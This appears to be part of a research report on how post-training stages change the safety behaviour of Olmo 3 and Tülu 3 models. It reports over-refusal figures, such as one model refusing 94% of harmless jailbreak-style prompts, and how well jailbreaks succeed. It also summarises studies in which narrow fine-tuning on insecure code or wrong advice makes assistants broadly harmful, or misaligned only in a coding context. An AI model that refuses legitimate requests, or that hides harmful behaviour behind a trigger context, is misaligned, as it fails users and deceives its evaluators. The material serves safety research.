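All five chat models scored higher after SFT than at the end of training. Much of the drop came from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Tülu 3 8B's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 on one well-known type, which tells the model it can "do anything now", but only from 98.4 to 94.7 on HarmBench, which consists mostly of direct harmful requests.

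The overall score is the average of six tests. Most reward refusals, and only two also penalise needless ones. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look similar, and WildJailbreak has harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Under the Olmo 3 scoring rules, a model that refused everything would get 100 on four tests, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44 on XSTest. Its average would be 82.4, higher than any Think model in the table. K2-V2, a model from another developer, scored 88.5 even though it refused 94% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

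The two halves of WildJailbreak give a better picture of what happened to the Olmo chat models:

| Model and stage | Refused harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B, SFT | 80.9% | 11.9% |
| Instruct 7B, DPO | 72.5% | 3.6% |
| Instruct 7B, final | 69.1% | 2.0% |
| Instruct 32B, SFT | 83.5% | 13.1% |
| Instruct 32B, DPO | 51.5% | 0.4% |
| Instruct 32B, final | 60.5% | 1.2% |

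DPO made both models less likely to refuse prompts written like jailbreaks, whether or not the prompts were harmful. The larger model refused 13 fewer of every hundred harmless prompts, but also 32 fewer of every hundred harmful ones.

This may be because many of the preferred answers in the comparisons came from Qwen3 32B. *Olmo 3* reports that Qwen3 32B, tested in the same mode, refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 0.7% of the harmless ones. If it responded similarly to jailbreaks in the preference data, DPO would have taught Olmo to prefer those answers. Comparisons can single out a harmful answer only if someone has marked it as the worse one.

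A measure that does not count refusals also shows some loss of safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to judge whether each answer substantially helped with a harmful request. They tested Olmo 3 7B, including the base model, on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
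|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT removed most of the base model's unsafe answers in both lines, and no later checkpoint was as safe as the chat model after SFT. Reinforcement learning without SFT gave mixed results. The base model gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench prompts after this training on general tasks, and to 10.3% after this training on following precise instructions.

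### One set of prompts, two sets of answers

The Think models' low scores after SFT probably come more from their demonstrations than from the loss. The developers reused Tülu 3's safety prompts but had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning and answers. These prompts made up about 4% of the data, close to the chat model's 5%.

The second round of SFT turned the Think checkpoint into a chat model by training it on answers without written reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, this raised the safety score from 65.8 to 89.5. The model had learned weak safeguards from its first set of demonstrations and learned much stronger ones from this set, without any training on comparisons or rewards in between.

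Some of the improvement may have come from dropping the reasoning. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning first, and all four gave more unsafe answers with reasoning. The increases ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest was not statistically significant. Qwen3's weights were the same in both modes, so its training data cannot explain the difference. The effect may differ in size in Olmo.

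Later training can add refusals as well as remove them. In *Olmo 3*, the safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Think model rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when reinforcement learning continued for about three times as long. The model refused 71.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, up from 25.6%, but needless refusals also rose, from 0.3% to 7.7%.

Developers cannot count on preference training to correct a bias learned from the demonstrations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that Tülu 3 models had learned from their SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these behaviours and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would grow stronger.

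### Insecure code and bad advice

Faulty demonstrations can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants to answer programming requests with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5 for programming.

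Two control datasets narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Training on insecure code did not have it either when the user asked for the code for educational purposes. An honest assistant could have written those answers, because the user had a legitimate reason to ask. The effect seems to depend on whether the demonstrations show an assistant acting against the user's interests.

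The effect also appears outside programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the model on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, and more than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Spotting subtle errors would take a reviewer who knows the subject, which makes this kind of fault expensive to prevent.

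Likelihood training on insecure code can have wider effects because a model can fit the demonstrations in more than one way. It can learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or become more like an assistant that harms its users in general. Either change makes the demonstrations more probable, and the loss does not favour the narrower one. As its title indicates, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives a similar explanation, based on internal features that represent a persona.

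*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding the assistant's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could lose its usual restraint by taking on a different persona. But the control datasets count against the idea that any narrow fine-tuning erodes safeguards, because training on secure code was just as narrow and did not have that effect. All of these experiments began with models already trained as assistants, so they do not show how the same demonstrations would affect a base model in its first round of SFT.

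Adding good demonstrations to bad ones can hide the problem rather than fix it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on insecure code mixed in different proportions with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models appeared aligned in standard tests at every proportion. But when a system prompt about coding came before the same kind of general question, some answers were misaligned, and these became more common as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly.

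A model that fit the mixture well would behave this way, because the harmful demonstrations all appeared in one context and the harmless ones in others. The model could make both sets probable by behaving differently in each context. Safety tests made up of ordinary questions would miss the harmful behaviour unless they also included the context where the model learned it.
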